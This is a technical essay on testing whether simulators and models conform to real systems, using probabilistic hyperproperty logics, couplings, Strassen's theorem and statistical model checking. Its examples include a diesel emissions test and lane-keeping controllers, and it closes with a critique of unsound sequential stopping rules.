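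Biewer and colleagues tried this in November 2020 on a three-year-old Nissan NV200 Evalia with a 110-horsepower Renault diesel engine. The car drove on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets it run in place, while a portable instrument measured nitrogen oxides (NOx) at the exhaust once a second. The input was the car's speed, and the output was the NOx over a whole test cycle, in milligrams per kilometre. They used this whole-cycle figure because the emission cleaning system sometimes regenerates at moments an observer cannot predict.

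The reference was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), an official 1,180-second test with four identical urban parts and one extra-urban part. Before the test, the driver completes three extra-urban parts and then lets the car cool for 6 to 36 hours at 20 to 30 degrees Celsius. Two runs of this cycle averaged 182 mg/km, more than twice the legal limit of 80 mg/km and about three times the 60.8 mg/km stated in the car's documents.

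Biewer and colleagues designed three variations and had each one driven twice:

- PermNEDC changes the order of the three driving phases within each urban part.
- DoubleNEDC consists of two official cycles in a row, so the second one starts with a hot engine.
- SineNEDC adds a wave to the official speed, which raises or lowers it by up to 5 km/h.

A run counted only if its speed stayed within 15 km/h of the official cycle. It then failed if its NOx emissions differed from 182 mg/km by more than 180 mg/km, so a run could emit almost twice the reference value and still pass.

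The new orders and lengths required retimings. For PermNEDC, a fixed retiming pairs each rearranged phase with its original. For DoubleNEDC, the retiming restarts the clock after 1,180 seconds so that each half lines up with the official cycle. The output must be retimed in the same way, because the car's total for the second half is compared with the official total. Biewer and colleagues call this synchronised retiming, in which the tester specifies how the output should shift when the input does.

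The table gives the results under these retimings, first with exact timing and then allowing the driver to be up to 3 seconds early or late. For DoubleNEDC it shows the second half, which had higher emissions.

| Run | NOx (mg/km) | Difference from 182 | Largest speed error, exact timing (km/h) | Verdict, exact timing | Verdict, 3 s allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PermNEDC, run 1 | 392 | 210 | 16 | does not count | fails |
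| PermNEDC, run 2 | 316 | 134 | 11 | passes | passes |
| DoubleNEDC, run 1 | 382 | 200 | 15 | fails | fails |
| DoubleNEDC, run 2 | 408 | 226 | 25 | does not count | fails |
| SineNEDC, run 1 | 483 | 301 | 18 | does not count | fails |
| SineNEDC, run 2 | 632 | 450 | 13 | fails | fails |

With exact timing, three of the six runs do not count because the driver strayed too far from the planned speed, and the car formally passes them. Much of that error was a matter of timing. In the first SineNEDC run, an allowance of 2 seconds reduces the largest speed error from 18 to 15 km/h, and an allowance of 5 seconds reduces it to 9 km/h. Once small delays are allowed, all six runs count and the car fails five of them. (The first PermNEDC run also fails without any allowance if the tester accepts every possible rearrangement of the official speeds, since the speeds then match to within 3 km/h.)

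DoubleNEDC gives the strongest evidence of manipulation. Many emission cleaning techniques need a hot engine to work properly, so the second half should have been cleaner. Instead, NOx rose from 229 to 382 mg/km in one run and from 207 to 408 in the other. Biewer and colleagues find no physical explanation, and note that software could detect the end of the official test with a simple timer. In the PermNEDC runs, the excess appeared mainly in the unchanged extra-urban part. SineNEDC is less conclusive because frequent acceleration can raise emissions. Biewer and colleagues nevertheless consider the increases, by factors of 2.7 and 3.5, too large for acceleration alone to explain.

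The study covers a single car, and repeated runs of the same cycle gave different results. The two SineNEDC runs differed by 149 mg/km. The two PermNEDC runs differed by only 76 mg/km, but they fell on opposite sides of the tolerance, so the car failed one and passed the other. Differences in driving may explain part of this variation, and the regeneration of the cleaning system may explain more. A formula for deterministic systems assumes that each input leads to one output, so the verdict can depend on a single unlucky run. Testing this car properly would require knowing how often its emissions exceed the tolerance on a given cycle.

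## Three ways to compare systems that behave randomly

A "for all, for all" formula rejects good models of noisy systems, and more testing makes rejection more certain. Suppose a simulated run and a real run drift more than 3 cm apart in only one of every 1,000 pairs. An engineer who compares ten independent pairs will almost certainly see no violation. With 1,000 pairs, the chance of seeing at least one is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. If the sensor noise follows a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, the formula is false for every tolerance. It is more useful to ask how often the runs differ by more than the tolerance, which requires a logic that can express probabilities.

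### Probabilities in place of quantifiers

HyperPSTL, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper, has formulas, which are true or false, and probability expressions, which are numbers. Its grammar, slightly simplified, is

φ ::= α | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U[a,b] φ | p ⋈ p
p ::= P^Π φ | f(p, …, p)

Here α is a condition on the values at one moment, and U is "until", from which one can derive "eventually" and "always". ⋈ is any comparison, such as < or ≥, and f is any arithmetic operation. Π is a set of trace variables, and P^Π φ is the probability that φ holds when one draws a random trace independently for each variable in Π.

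Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, explain what this adds to older probabilistic logics, using a sister logic for systems that move in discrete steps. A formula can give the probability of a condition on several traces drawn together, do arithmetic with the probabilities of different traces, or put one probability inside another. Each of these yields a different definition of conformance. (The family is still growing: *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026) and *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) are recent additions.)

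To assign probabilities to the pooled traces of both systems, imagine a machine that tosses a fair coin before each run. On heads it runs the simulator (origin label o = 0), and on tails the robot (o = 1), with the same commands. The probability that the simulator satisfies φ is then a conditional probability, which HyperPSTL can express as a ratio:

P^{π₁}(φ | o₁ = 0) = P^{π₁}(φ ∧ o₁ = 0) / P^{π₁}(o₁ = 0)

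Wang and colleagues use a ratio of this kind to prove that HyperPSTL can express properties that its single-trace version can't. Their grammar allows each basic condition to refer to only one trace. But they measure the distance between two traces in one of their formulas, and the definitions below need to do the same.

### The three definitions

(ε, δ)-conformance is the definition of Qin and colleagues. A model trace and a real trace must lie within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. With pointwise distance, this is

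P^{π₁,π₂}( □(|d₁ − d₂| ≤ ε) | o₁ = 0 ∧ o₂ = 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ

If ε is 3 cm and δ is 0.05, then 95% of pairs must stay within 3 cm. The definition puts no limit on the other 5%, which may be 4 cm apart or 4 m. Qin and colleagues therefore add a measure of risk, such as the conditional value-at-risk, which here is the average distance over the worst 5% of pairs. A single ε may also be too crude for a model that is accurate at low speed but poor at high speed. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) replaces ε with a bound that depends on the current state and input, and applies this bound to the gap between a set of equations and a detailed stochastic simulator.

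c-approximate conformance, from the 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues, never compares one trace with another. It requires that for every requirement φ in a chosen set Φ

| P^{π₁}(φ | o₁ = 0) − P^{π₂}(φ | o₂ = 1) | < c

where φ refers to π₁ in the first probability and to π₂ in the second. The set is usually infinite. For docking it might contain ◇[0,t] (d ≤ 5) for every time t. The probability of having docked by time t can only rise with t, so each system has a rising curve, and the systems conform if the two curves are never c or more apart. Each single requirement gives a HyperPSTL formula, but the whole infinite set does not fit into one.

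A third definition nests one probability in another, and is a probabilistic relative of "for all, there exists". It requires that most real traces have a fair chance of a close model trace:

P^{π₂}( P^{π₁}( □(|d₁ − d₂| ≤ ε) | o₁ = 0 ) ≥ p | o₂ = 1 ) ≥ q

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.9, for at least 90% of the robot's traces, a fresh simulated run must have at least a 20% chance of landing close to the trace. This nesting of one probability inside another follows a formula that Wang and colleagues wrote for a network of queues. Their formula required that, for most runs, a second server be about equally likely to overload much earlier or much later than the first.

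Nested conformance shares the weaknesses of "for all, there exists" in a milder form. A simulator that is perfect in half its runs and drives through the wall in the other half can pass, unless one also requires conformance in the other direction. Even then, the requirement constrains frequencies only loosely. If the simulated robot passes an obstacle on the left in 50% of runs and the real one does so in 80%, every trace on either side may still have at least a 20% chance of a match.

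### A system that does not conform to itself

Suppose two systems each output a number drawn uniformly and independently from between 0 and 1. Each pair of outputs is a point in a square of area 1. The pairs that differ by more than 0.1 fill two triangles in opposite corners, with a combined area of 0.9² = 0.81. So the outputs come within 0.1 of each other only 19% of the time. For outputs between 0 and a, Qin and colleagues give the probability of coming within ε of each other as 2ε/a − ε²/a².

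Suppose the two systems are the same machine, run twice. For ε = 0.1, the machine conforms to itself only if δ is at least 0.81. By the c-approximate definition it conforms perfectly, since both runs satisfy any requirement with the same probability. The nested definition falls in between. An output between 0.1 and 0.9 has a 20% chance of a match, and this chance drops to 10% at either end of the output range, so the machine passes for any p up to 0.1.

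Longer traces make this much worse. If the output is a fresh random number at each of eleven samples, two independent traces stay within 0.1 of each other throughout in only about one in 86 million pairs. Nested conformance has the same problem, because even the most favourable trace has only about a one in 49 million chance of being matched. An engineer would have to adjust p to the length and noisiness of the traces, which makes it hard to say what a "fair chance" is.

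The opposite failure can occur without randomness. Suppose the simulated robot always stops 4.5 cm from the dock, and the real robot always follows the same course 1 cm farther out and stops at 5.5 cm. Every pair of traces is within 1 cm, so the robots are (ε, δ)-conformant for ε = 1 cm and any δ. But the simulated robot satisfies "within 5 cm in ten seconds" with probability 1, and the real robot satisfies it with probability 0. So neither definition implies the other. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) links the sensitivity of such probabilities to how much probability lies near the boundary between satisfying and violating the requirement, which in this example is all of it.

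### Matching the runs or matching the requirements

Qin and colleagues object to c-approximate conformance because it depends on the task. Two systems can satisfy a requirement equally often and still behave very differently. If the simulated robot docks in 99% of runs by driving straight, and the real one docks in 99% of runs by scraping along a wall, a test that checks only docking would not distinguish them. The robots may also fail for different reasons. If the simulated robot fails when its battery is low and the real one fails when the floor is wet, fixing the fault that appears in simulation would not help the real one.

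In 2021, Wang and colleagues treated conformance as a matter of function and accepted that two conforming systems may differ greatly on requirements nobody is interested in. They contrast conformance with bisimulation, a stricter relation from computer science that matches the executions of two systems one by one.

In their best example, a neural network replaces a slower lane-keeping controller. The original uses model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, and the network is trained to imitate it. The car should return to the centre of its lane as promptly as before, but the steering angles can differ on the way. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the probability that the car had settled by time t, for every t. With 30 neurons per layer, the largest gap between the two controllers' probabilities was almost the maximum possible. With 45 neurons it was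 about 0.36, so the controllers conformed for c = 0.40 but not for c = 0.25. They conclude that a large enough network can replace the original. That seems generous, since the probability of having settled differs by about 36 percentage points at some moment.

Which side is right depends on whether the list of requirements is complete. The list may be complete for a component with one job, but it rarely is for a simulator, because engineers will use the simulator to check requirements they haven't thought of yet. Abbas and colleagues argue that nobody writes down most of what a machine should do, which also favours comparing traces.

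Qin and colleagues also reject divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. Their example is a system that always outputs 0 and another that always outputs ε. The traces are close, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best-known divergence, is infinite. They add that a distance between traces is in the same units as the requirements and is far easier for an engineer to interpret than a divergence.

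The example does not count against the Wasserstein distance, which is also on their list. This is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, and here it is ε. Their other example is the pair of uniform outputs, where the divergence is zero although the traces are usually far apart. I think this example counts in favour of the divergence, at least for judging a simulator, because zero divergence means that the simulator produces every behaviour exactly as often as the real system does, which is the best a simulator can do.

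The rejection is right for one use, predicting what the robot will do on its next run, because even a perfect simulator fails at this when the outcome is mostly chance.

### Coupling

A coupling is a rule for drawing a model trace and a real trace jointly while each keeps its own distribution. The choice of coupling doesn't affect c-approximate conformance, because every probability in it involves a single trace. But it heavily affects (ε, δ)-conformance, and Qin and colleagues don't use one coupling consistently. In their framework, they evaluate both outputs at the same outcome of the underlying randomness, which amounts to sharing the noise. In their theorem on estimating conformance from data, they draw the two traces independently, and in their plots, they pair traces that start from the same initial condition.

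In this example, the model outputs a random number u between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each of three real systems produces an output within 0.1 of the model's. "Shared noise" means that the model and the real system use the same u. "Best match" is the highest probability of outputs within 0.1 of each other that any coupling achieves.

| Real system's output | Independent draws | Shared noise | Best match |
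|---|---|---|---|
| u | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 − u | 19% | 10% | 100% |
| u/2 | 19% | 20% | 60% |

Independent draws give 19% in every row, so they cannot distinguish a perfect model from one whose outputs spread over twice the real range. They mix up the mismatch between the systems with the noise inside each. (For some purposes the noise is the point. Wang and colleagues compare independent runs of a single powertrain to find out how much its startup time varies.)

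Sharing the noise corrects the result in the first row but makes the result in the second row wrong. A system that outputs 1 − u has exactly the same distribution as one that outputs u. The result still drops to 10% because the two systems use their random number in opposite directions, a programming detail that has no bearing on fidelity.

A real robot and its simulator can't share all their randomness, because nobody can feed the simulator's random numbers into the friction of a real wheel. Engineers can still match what they control or measure, such as the starting position, the commands and the battery charge. The more of the variation these account for, the more the remaining distance between the two systems' behavior reflects errors in the model.

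The same difficulty affects Qin and colleagues' stricter definition for inputs an adversary might choose. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the traces stay within ε of each other even for the worst input. The worst input may change with the noise, so a direct check would have to hold the noise fixed and try every input. A simulator can hold the noise fixed by reusing its random numbers, but a robot can't repeat a run with the same noise and a different command.

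### Strassen's theorem and total variation

The best match does not depend on how either system uses its noise. It also has an exact formula, Strassen's theorem, which *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) gives in this form. Let A be a closed set of traces, and let A^ε contain every trace within ε of some trace in A. Write P_M and P_R for the probabilities under the model and the real system. Then

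lowest Pr(distance > ε) over all couplings = highest P_M(A) − P_R(A^ε) over all A

(Strictly, these are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound.)

One half of this is easy to see. The model's trace falls in A with probability P_M(A), and any real trace within ε of it must then lie in A^ε. The real system's trace lies in A^ε with probability P_R(A^ε), so under any coupling the two traces are more than ε apart with probability at least P_M(A) − P_R(A^ε). The harder half is to show that there is no other obstacle, so couplings can get as close as one likes to the supremum of this bound over all sets A.

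The last row of the table shows both halves. Let A contain the outputs above 0.6 or, to keep it closed, those from slightly above 0.6 upwards. The model's output falls there 40% of the time. The real output never exceeds 0.5, so it is never within 0.1 of A, and at least 40% of pairs must fail. Pairing each model output x up to 0.6 with the real output 5x/6, which is at most 0.1 away, makes the other 60% succeed. The real system produces each value up to 0.5 often enough for this pairing, and the leftover outputs can be paired in any way.

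*A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (2014) states the theorem as an equivalence. Some coupling keeps the traces within ε with probability at least 1 − δ exactly when, for every set A,

P_M(A) ≤ P_R(A^ε) + δ

Let A be the set of traces that satisfy some requirement. The inequality means that the probability that the model satisfies the requirement is at most δ higher than the probability that the real system comes within ε of satisfying it. So (ε, δ)-conformance under the best match is a form of agreement on all requirements at once, with a slack of δ in the probability and ε in the requirement. The robots that stop at 4.5 cm and 5.5 cm pass for ε = 1 cm because the real robot always comes within 1 cm of docking.

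When ε = 0, A^ε is A itself, and the formula gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two systems in the probability of any event. If it is 0.05, some coupling makes the two traces identical 95% of the time. *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (2014) notes that if two systems are close in this sense, computing the probability of an event in one gives good bounds on its probability in the other.

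For a class of continuous-time random systems, *Topologies of Stochastic Markov Models* (2014) treats the largest difference over all requirements in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, as a total variation distance. The two definitions of conformance are independent in general, but when the set of requirements is broad enough, c-approximate conformance therefore amounts to a small total variation distance, and so to (ε, δ)-conformance with ε = 0 and the best match.

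Total variation is too strict for systems with little or no noise, because it ignores how far apart two different traces are. If both systems are deterministic, a constant offset of a thousandth of a millimetre gives the maximum distance of 1. A positive ε solves this problem.

HyperPSTL has no operator for "there is a coupling" because its probability operator always draws traces independently. An experimenter also can't draw pairs from the best coupling without knowing both distributions, so a test has to estimate the best match from separate batches of runs. However, a guarantee carries over from the model to the real system as long as one suitable coupling exists.

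### A die made from coin tosses

Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, use a small example of what they call probabilistic conformance. The real system is a six-sided die, and the model is a procedure that imitates it by tossing a fair coin. Knuth and Yao published such a procedure in 1976:

1. One toss chooses between the low numbers (1, 2, 3) and the high numbers (4, 5, 6).
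2. Two more tosses have four equally likely results. Three of them select the three numbers in the chosen half.
3. The fourth result selects nothing, and one repeats the two tosses.

Let r be the probability that the procedure ends in 1 once the first toss has chosen the low numbers. The next two tosses give 1 with probability 1/4 and lead back to the same position with probability 1/4, so r = 1/4 + r/4 and r = 1/3. The first toss chooses the low numbers half the time, so the probability of a 1 is 1/6. The same calculation works for the other faces.

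The condition for conformance is that for each number l from 1 to 6

P(◇ die₁ = l) = P(◇ die₂ = l)

This is the c-approximate definition with exact equality, and it constrains only the final number. A die needs one roll, while the coin procedure takes 11/3 tosses on average and a quarter of the time has no result after three tosses. This difference in execution doesn't matter in a board game, which is a reason to choose the requirements to suit the purpose.

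We can compare this procedure with two worse ones. The first always stops after three tosses. It assigns one of the eight possible results to each face and the remaining two to faces 1 and 2, so faces 1 and 2 each come up with probability 1/4 and every other face with probability 1/8. The second ignores the coin and always reports a six.

| Measure | Knuth–Yao | Three tosses | Always six |
|---|---|---|---|
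| Largest difference for one face | 0 | 1/12 | 5/6 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| Same number, independent draws | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Same number, best match | 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Share of real rolls with at least a 1/8 chance of a match | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

With c = 0.1, the three-toss procedure passes on the six single faces. It fails once an engineer adds the requirement "the number is 1 or 2", which has probability 1/2 under the procedure but 1/3 for a fair die. The verdict can therefore depend as much on the choice of requirements as on c. Comparing independent draws doesn't help here, because a fair die matches any independent guess one time in six, even if the guess is always six. Nested conformance rejects the constant six but, for p = 1/8, accepts the three-toss procedure.

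Ábrahám and colleagues wanted a program to find the coin procedure. They described many possible procedures as one system with open choices. A scheduler is a rule that settles every choice, so each scheduler corresponds to one procedure. They then used a solver to search for a scheduler that gives all six faces the right probability. They prove that no algorithm can decide all formulas of their logic for such systems. The problem becomes solvable if the scheduler's choices may not depend on earlier steps or on chance, because there are then only finitely many schedulers.

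They started from Knuth and Yao's solution and added alternative transitions, first from one state, then from two and then from three. The solver found a correct procedure each time, but for a system with only 20 states it took 38 minutes, 1.8 hours and 16.6 hours on a laptop. A robot simulator has vastly more states, so in practice engineers have to estimate the probabilities from sampled runs.

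## Testing conformance from sampled traces

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a system meets a requirement by running the system many times, instead of calculating it from the system's equations. It works on black-box systems, and the number of runs it needs does not grow with the number of states. Wang and colleagues built one such test for formulas over pairs of traces in 2019 and another for c-approximate conformance in 2021. Both tests are easy to carry out, but their rules for when to stop contain a mistake that many tools in this field share.

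### Counting the pairs that exceed the tolerance

Take (ε, δ)-conformance for the docking robot, with ε = 3 cm and δ = 0.01. The engineer wants to know whether fewer than 1% of pairs drift more than 3 cm apart. The test of Wang and colleagues goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of fresh pairs, each with one new simulated run and one new real run.
2. Count the failures, which are the pairs that exceed 3 cm. Call the total so far T, and the number of pairs so far N.
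3. If T/N is below 1%, the provisional verdict is "conforms". If it is above 1%, the verdict is "does not conform".
4. Calculate the error level of that verdict.
5. Stop if the error level is within a chosen limit, such as 5%. Otherwise draw another batch.

The error level comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the true failure rate were exactly p, the number of failures would follow a binomial distribution. The error level of "conforms" is the probability of T or fewer failures at that rate:

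sum over k from 0 to T of C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of N. For "does not conform", one adds up the probabilities of T or more failures instead.

With no failures, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ᴺ. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495 and 0.99²⁹⁸ is just over 0.05, it takes 299 pairs without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that at most 1% of pairs exceed the tolerance. The engineer needs 473 pairs if one fails and 628 if two fail. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this robot conforms. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, 299 pairs in a row would all pass less than 5% of the time.

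Each pair must use a new simulated run and a new real run because the binomial formula assumes independent trials. An engineer with 1,000 simulated runs and 50 real ones could form 50,000 pairs, but one unusual real run could then cause up to 1,000 failures. At most 50 of those pairs can be independent. If none of the 50 fails, the engineer can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 5.8% of pairs exceed the tolerance.

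Wang and colleagues mention other interval formulas, such as the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals, which need fewer samples but are correct only in the limit of many samples. They seem a poor choice for conformance, where the failure rate should be close to zero. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) classes both formulas as unsound, meaning that for some true values their error rate is higher than the stated one. The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is worse. Budde and colleagues tested it on a quantity that is zero except in one run out of 1,000, with 500 runs per experiment. The nominally 95% interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time, because most experiments did not include the rare run and so produced a zero-width interval at zero.

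In 2019 Wang and colleagues tried the counting test on pairs of runs of the Toyota powertrain model, with random variation in engine speed. They asked how often two runs differ by more than 0.20 s in the time that the air-to-fuel ratio takes to recover. To show that at least 95% of pairs stay within that limit, the test used 59 samples on average for an error limit of 5%, and 90 for a limit of 1%. For 99% of pairs it used about 300 and about 460. The smallest possible numbers, with no failures, are 59, 90, 299 and 459, so the test can hardly ever have met a failing pair. (Qin and colleagues turn the question round: they fix the share of pairs and estimate the distance, using conformal prediction.)

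The same paper handles nested formulas, which the third definition of conformance needs. For each real trace, the program runs the counting test on simulated traces to decide whether a new simulated run is likely enough to land close to it. It then counts the real traces that passed, allowing for the number of these verdicts that may be wrong. This suits a robot, because each real trace is recorded once and only the simulator has to run many times. But the chance of a match varies between real traces, so for some it will be very close to the threshold, where the counting test is least reliable.

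### Comparing infinitely many requirements

c-approximate conformance compares the probabilities of many requirements, such as "the robot docks within t seconds" for every t. Testing them one at a time would never end. Wang and colleagues get round this with monotonicity: a robot that has docked within 6 seconds has also docked within 7. So a trace's answers to all these requirements are contained in one number, its docking time.

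Let F(t) and G(t) be the probabilities that the simulated and the real robot, respectively, have docked by time t. These are the distribution functions of the two docking times. The true gap γ is the largest value of |F(t) − G(t)|, and the systems conform if γ < c.

A threshold can play the same role as a deadline. For "the voltage error always stays below a", the tester records the largest error in the run.

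The engineer doesn't know F and G, but can estimate them from sampled runs. After n simulated runs, Fₙ(t) is the fraction that docked by time t, and after m real runs, Gₘ(t) is the corresponding fraction. The measured gap g is the largest difference between Fₙ(t) and Gₘ(t) over all t. The test returns "conforms" if g < c and "does not conform" if g > c.

To find the error level, split the measured difference into the true difference and the sampling error:

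Fₙ − Gₘ = (F − G) + [(Fₙ − F) − (Gₘ − G)]

Let the sampling error e be the largest absolute value of the bracket over all t. Then g and γ differ by at most e. If the test returns "conforms" although γ > c, e must be larger than c − g. If it returns "does not conform" although γ < c, e must be larger than g − c. So a wrong verdict requires e > |g − c|.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two samples, supplies the distribution of e. For large samples,

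Pr(e > x) ≈ 2 exp(−2x² · nm/(n + m))

and putting |g − c| in place of x gives the error level. The ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would be of little use here, because it asks whether two distributions are identical. No simulator is perfect, so with enough runs every simulator fails it, and a pass may just mean that there were too few runs. The version of Wang and colleagues tolerates a difference of up to c and attaches an error level to both verdicts.

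Suppose the measured gap is 0.05 away from c and the error limit is 5%. Then nm/(n + m) must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), which is about 738. With equal numbers on both sides, nm/(n + m) is n/2, so the engineer needs 1,476 simulated and 1,476 real runs. If the engineer can generate as many simulated runs as needed, nm/(n + m) approaches m as n grows, and 738 real runs are enough. At a minute per trial, those real runs take about twelve hours of docking. Halving the distance from c quadruples the required runs and the docking time.

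The figure of 1,476 is less secure than it looks. The formula for e is a large-sample limit, and its standard derivation assumes that both samples come from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues apply it to systems that may differ without proving that it still holds. It may well do so, but there is a safe alternative. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Budde and colleagues recommend for a related purpose, holds for a single sample of any size:

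Pr(largest |Gₘ − G| > x) ≤ 2 exp(−2mx²)

Applying the inequality separately to the real and simulated samples, with half the permitted error and half the permitted distance for each, requires 3,506 runs from each. If simulated runs are unlimited, the figure of 738 real runs still holds, because only the real sample has an error. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the same inequality for quantiles and the conditional value-at-risk.

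The step from monotonicity to distribution functions works for one deadline or one threshold. Wang and colleagues extend it to several parameters, where it can fail. For example, both *a* and *t* can vary in the requirement "the robot comes within *a* centimetres in *t* seconds". A robot that is 10 cm away at second 3 and 3 cm away at second 8 meets the requirement for (10 cm, 3 s) and for (3 cm, 8 s), but not for (3 cm, 3 s). No single pair of values determines which requirements this trace meets, so the probabilities over all *a* and *t* need not form a distribution function, and the theory behind the test does not apply. An engineer can still choose a finite list of deadlines and distances and divide the permitted error among them.

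### Powertrain, lane keeping and power grid

Wang and colleagues tried the second test on three pairs of systems. They compared the startup times of the full and simplified powertrain models, with an engine speed of 1,600 revolutions per minute and random noise with a standard deviation of 18. For lane keeping, they compared neural-network controllers with the predictive controller that the networks imitate, in the same simulated car at 15 m/s with random starting conditions. The third pair was a detailed and an averaged model of a 100-kilowatt solar array on a power grid. Sunlight dropped from 1,000 to roughly 650 watts per square metre and recovered, and they recorded the largest error in the direct-current voltage.

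The table gives the measured gap when the test stopped and the number of samples used. For the powertrain and the power grid, the paper's text and its results tables give different values of c, and the numbers here come from the results tables.

| Comparison | c | Measured gap | Samples, 95% confidence | Samples, 99% confidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powertrain | 0.40 | 1.00 | 19 | 39 | does not conform |
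| Powertrain | 0.05 | 1.00 | 8 | 16 | does not conform |
| Lane keeping, 30 neurons per layer | 0.40 | 0.98–1.00 | 19 | 43 | does not conform |
| Lane keeping, 45 neurons per layer | 0.40 | 0.36 | 3,600 | 10,000 | conforms |
| Lane keeping, 45 neurons per layer | 0.25 | 0.37–0.42 | 250 | 950 | does not conform |
| Lane keeping, 45 neurons per layer | 0.05 | 0.36–0.38 | 73 | 130 | does not conform |
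| Power grid | 0.40 | 1.00 | 19 | 39 | does not conform |
| Power grid | 0.05 | 0.94–1.00 | 8 | 18 | does not conform |

The number of samples needed depends almost entirely on how close the gap is to c. The network with 45 neurons per layer has a gap of about 0.36, so showing that the gap is above 0.05 takes only 73 samples, while showing that it is below 0.40 takes thousands.

Wang and colleagues also report gaps of 0.31 for 60 neurons per layer and 0.35 for 300, and suggest that the largest network is overfitted, meaning it has learned accidental details of its training data. The numbers are too noisy to support this. The paper also reports 0.31 for the network with 45 neurons, but in its table that network ends anywhere between 0.35 and 0.42.

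The simplified powertrain and power grid models clearly fail, because repeated runs are unlikely to keep giving a gap near 1 by chance, even with an approximate formula and as few as 8 samples. These findings are useful because both models had a good reputation. But the gap, like the total variation distance, can reach 1 because of a tiny constant difference, so an engineer deciding whether a simplified model is good enough would also want to see the difference in seconds or volts.

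In all three cases both sides were simulations, and in the 2019 paper's powertrain runs both members of each pair came from one simulator. A laptop can generate as many independent simulated runs as the test needs, even 10,000. Driving a real car back to the centre of its lane 10,000 times to determine whether a gap is 0.36 or 0.40 would be impractical. These experiments therefore show that the statistics can be computed for complicated models, but not how well the tests would work on a physical system.

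### What goes wrong when the test looks repeatedly

Both algorithms calculate an error level after every batch and stop as soon as it is low enough. But the formulas for the error level are valid when the number of runs is fixed in advance, and checking repeatedly makes a convincing result more likely to arise by chance.

Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1%, and an engineer wants to show that it is below 1%. The engineer tests 299 pairs and passes the simulator if none fails. Otherwise, the engineer extends the sample to 473 pairs and passes the simulator if at most one has failed. If more have failed, the engineer extends the sample to 628 pairs and passes the simulator if at most two have failed. Each of these rules, used alone, wrongly passes the simulator slightly less than 5% of the time. Used in sequence, they wrongly pass it 9.3% of the time, and each further extension raises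 that rate.

The proofs in both papers don't account for this. They group the possible experiments by the step at which the test stops, and assume that at least 95% of those that stop at any given step reach the right verdict. The fixed-sample formula doesn't imply that, because the experiments that stop at a step are the ones whose counts happened to look decisive.

The first step gives a counterexample. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.9%, so "conforms" is the correct verdict, and the engineer checks the result after every pair. If the first pair succeeds, the test continues. If it fails, the error level of "does not conform" is 1%, so the test stops with that verdict. Every experiment that stops after one pair is therefore wrong, but the proof requires 95% of them to be right.

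If the true failure rate moves from just below 1% to just above it, the recorded pairs look practically the same, so the test gives each verdict about as often as before, but the correct verdict has changed. If the test wrongly returns "does not conform" in a fraction q of experiments below the threshold, it wrongly returns "conforms" in a fraction of about 1 − q above it. The two error rates therefore add up to about 1, and at least one of them is about 50% or more, whatever limit the engineer set. For a threshold of 50%, where failures and successes are symmetrical, both error rates are close to 50%.

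This argument needs the test to stop eventually even when the true rate equals the threshold. The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its true value, guarantees that it does. The fixed-sample interval shrinks like 1/√N, but the average's largest deviations shrink slightly more slowly, so the interval eventually excludes the threshold. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove more generally that for a broad class of standard intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, there are true values that the interval will, with probability 1, exclude at some point.

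Wang and colleagues assume that the true rate is not exactly equal to the threshold, but this doesn't prevent errors when the rate is merely close to it. They also repeated the 2019 test 100 times in each setting, and it was right in 98 to 100 of those runs. These results support the test in those settings, but an experiment with hardly any failing pairs is too far from the threshold to reveal the error.

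The mistake is common. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of ten tools that automatically set the number of runs when estimating a probability, and found that only two of the methods were sound. Kueffner and colleagues list six papers on a related problem whose correctness proofs fail for the same reason. They add that they could not find a case where the existing implementations reliably go wrong, because those use a very conservative interval. This is somewhat reassuring for tools that stop once an interval is narrow, but much less so for the tests of Wang and colleagues. Those tests stop once the threshold falls outside the interval, so they directly favor moments when the interval is misleading.

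### Sound ways to stop

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand. Budde and colleagues recommend calculating it for the worst case. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson method needs at most 9,701 runs, while the Okamoto bound, which many tools use, requires 18,445. A two-step method often reduces the number of runs. It uses part of the permitted error to get a rough estimate, then calculates from that estimate how many more runs are needed.

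The figure of 299 pairs also remains valid if the engineer sticks to it. The engineer can check pairs as they come in and stop at the first failure, since the simulator can pass only at pair 299. But the engineer may not extend the test to 473 pairs after seeing a failure at, say, pair 200.

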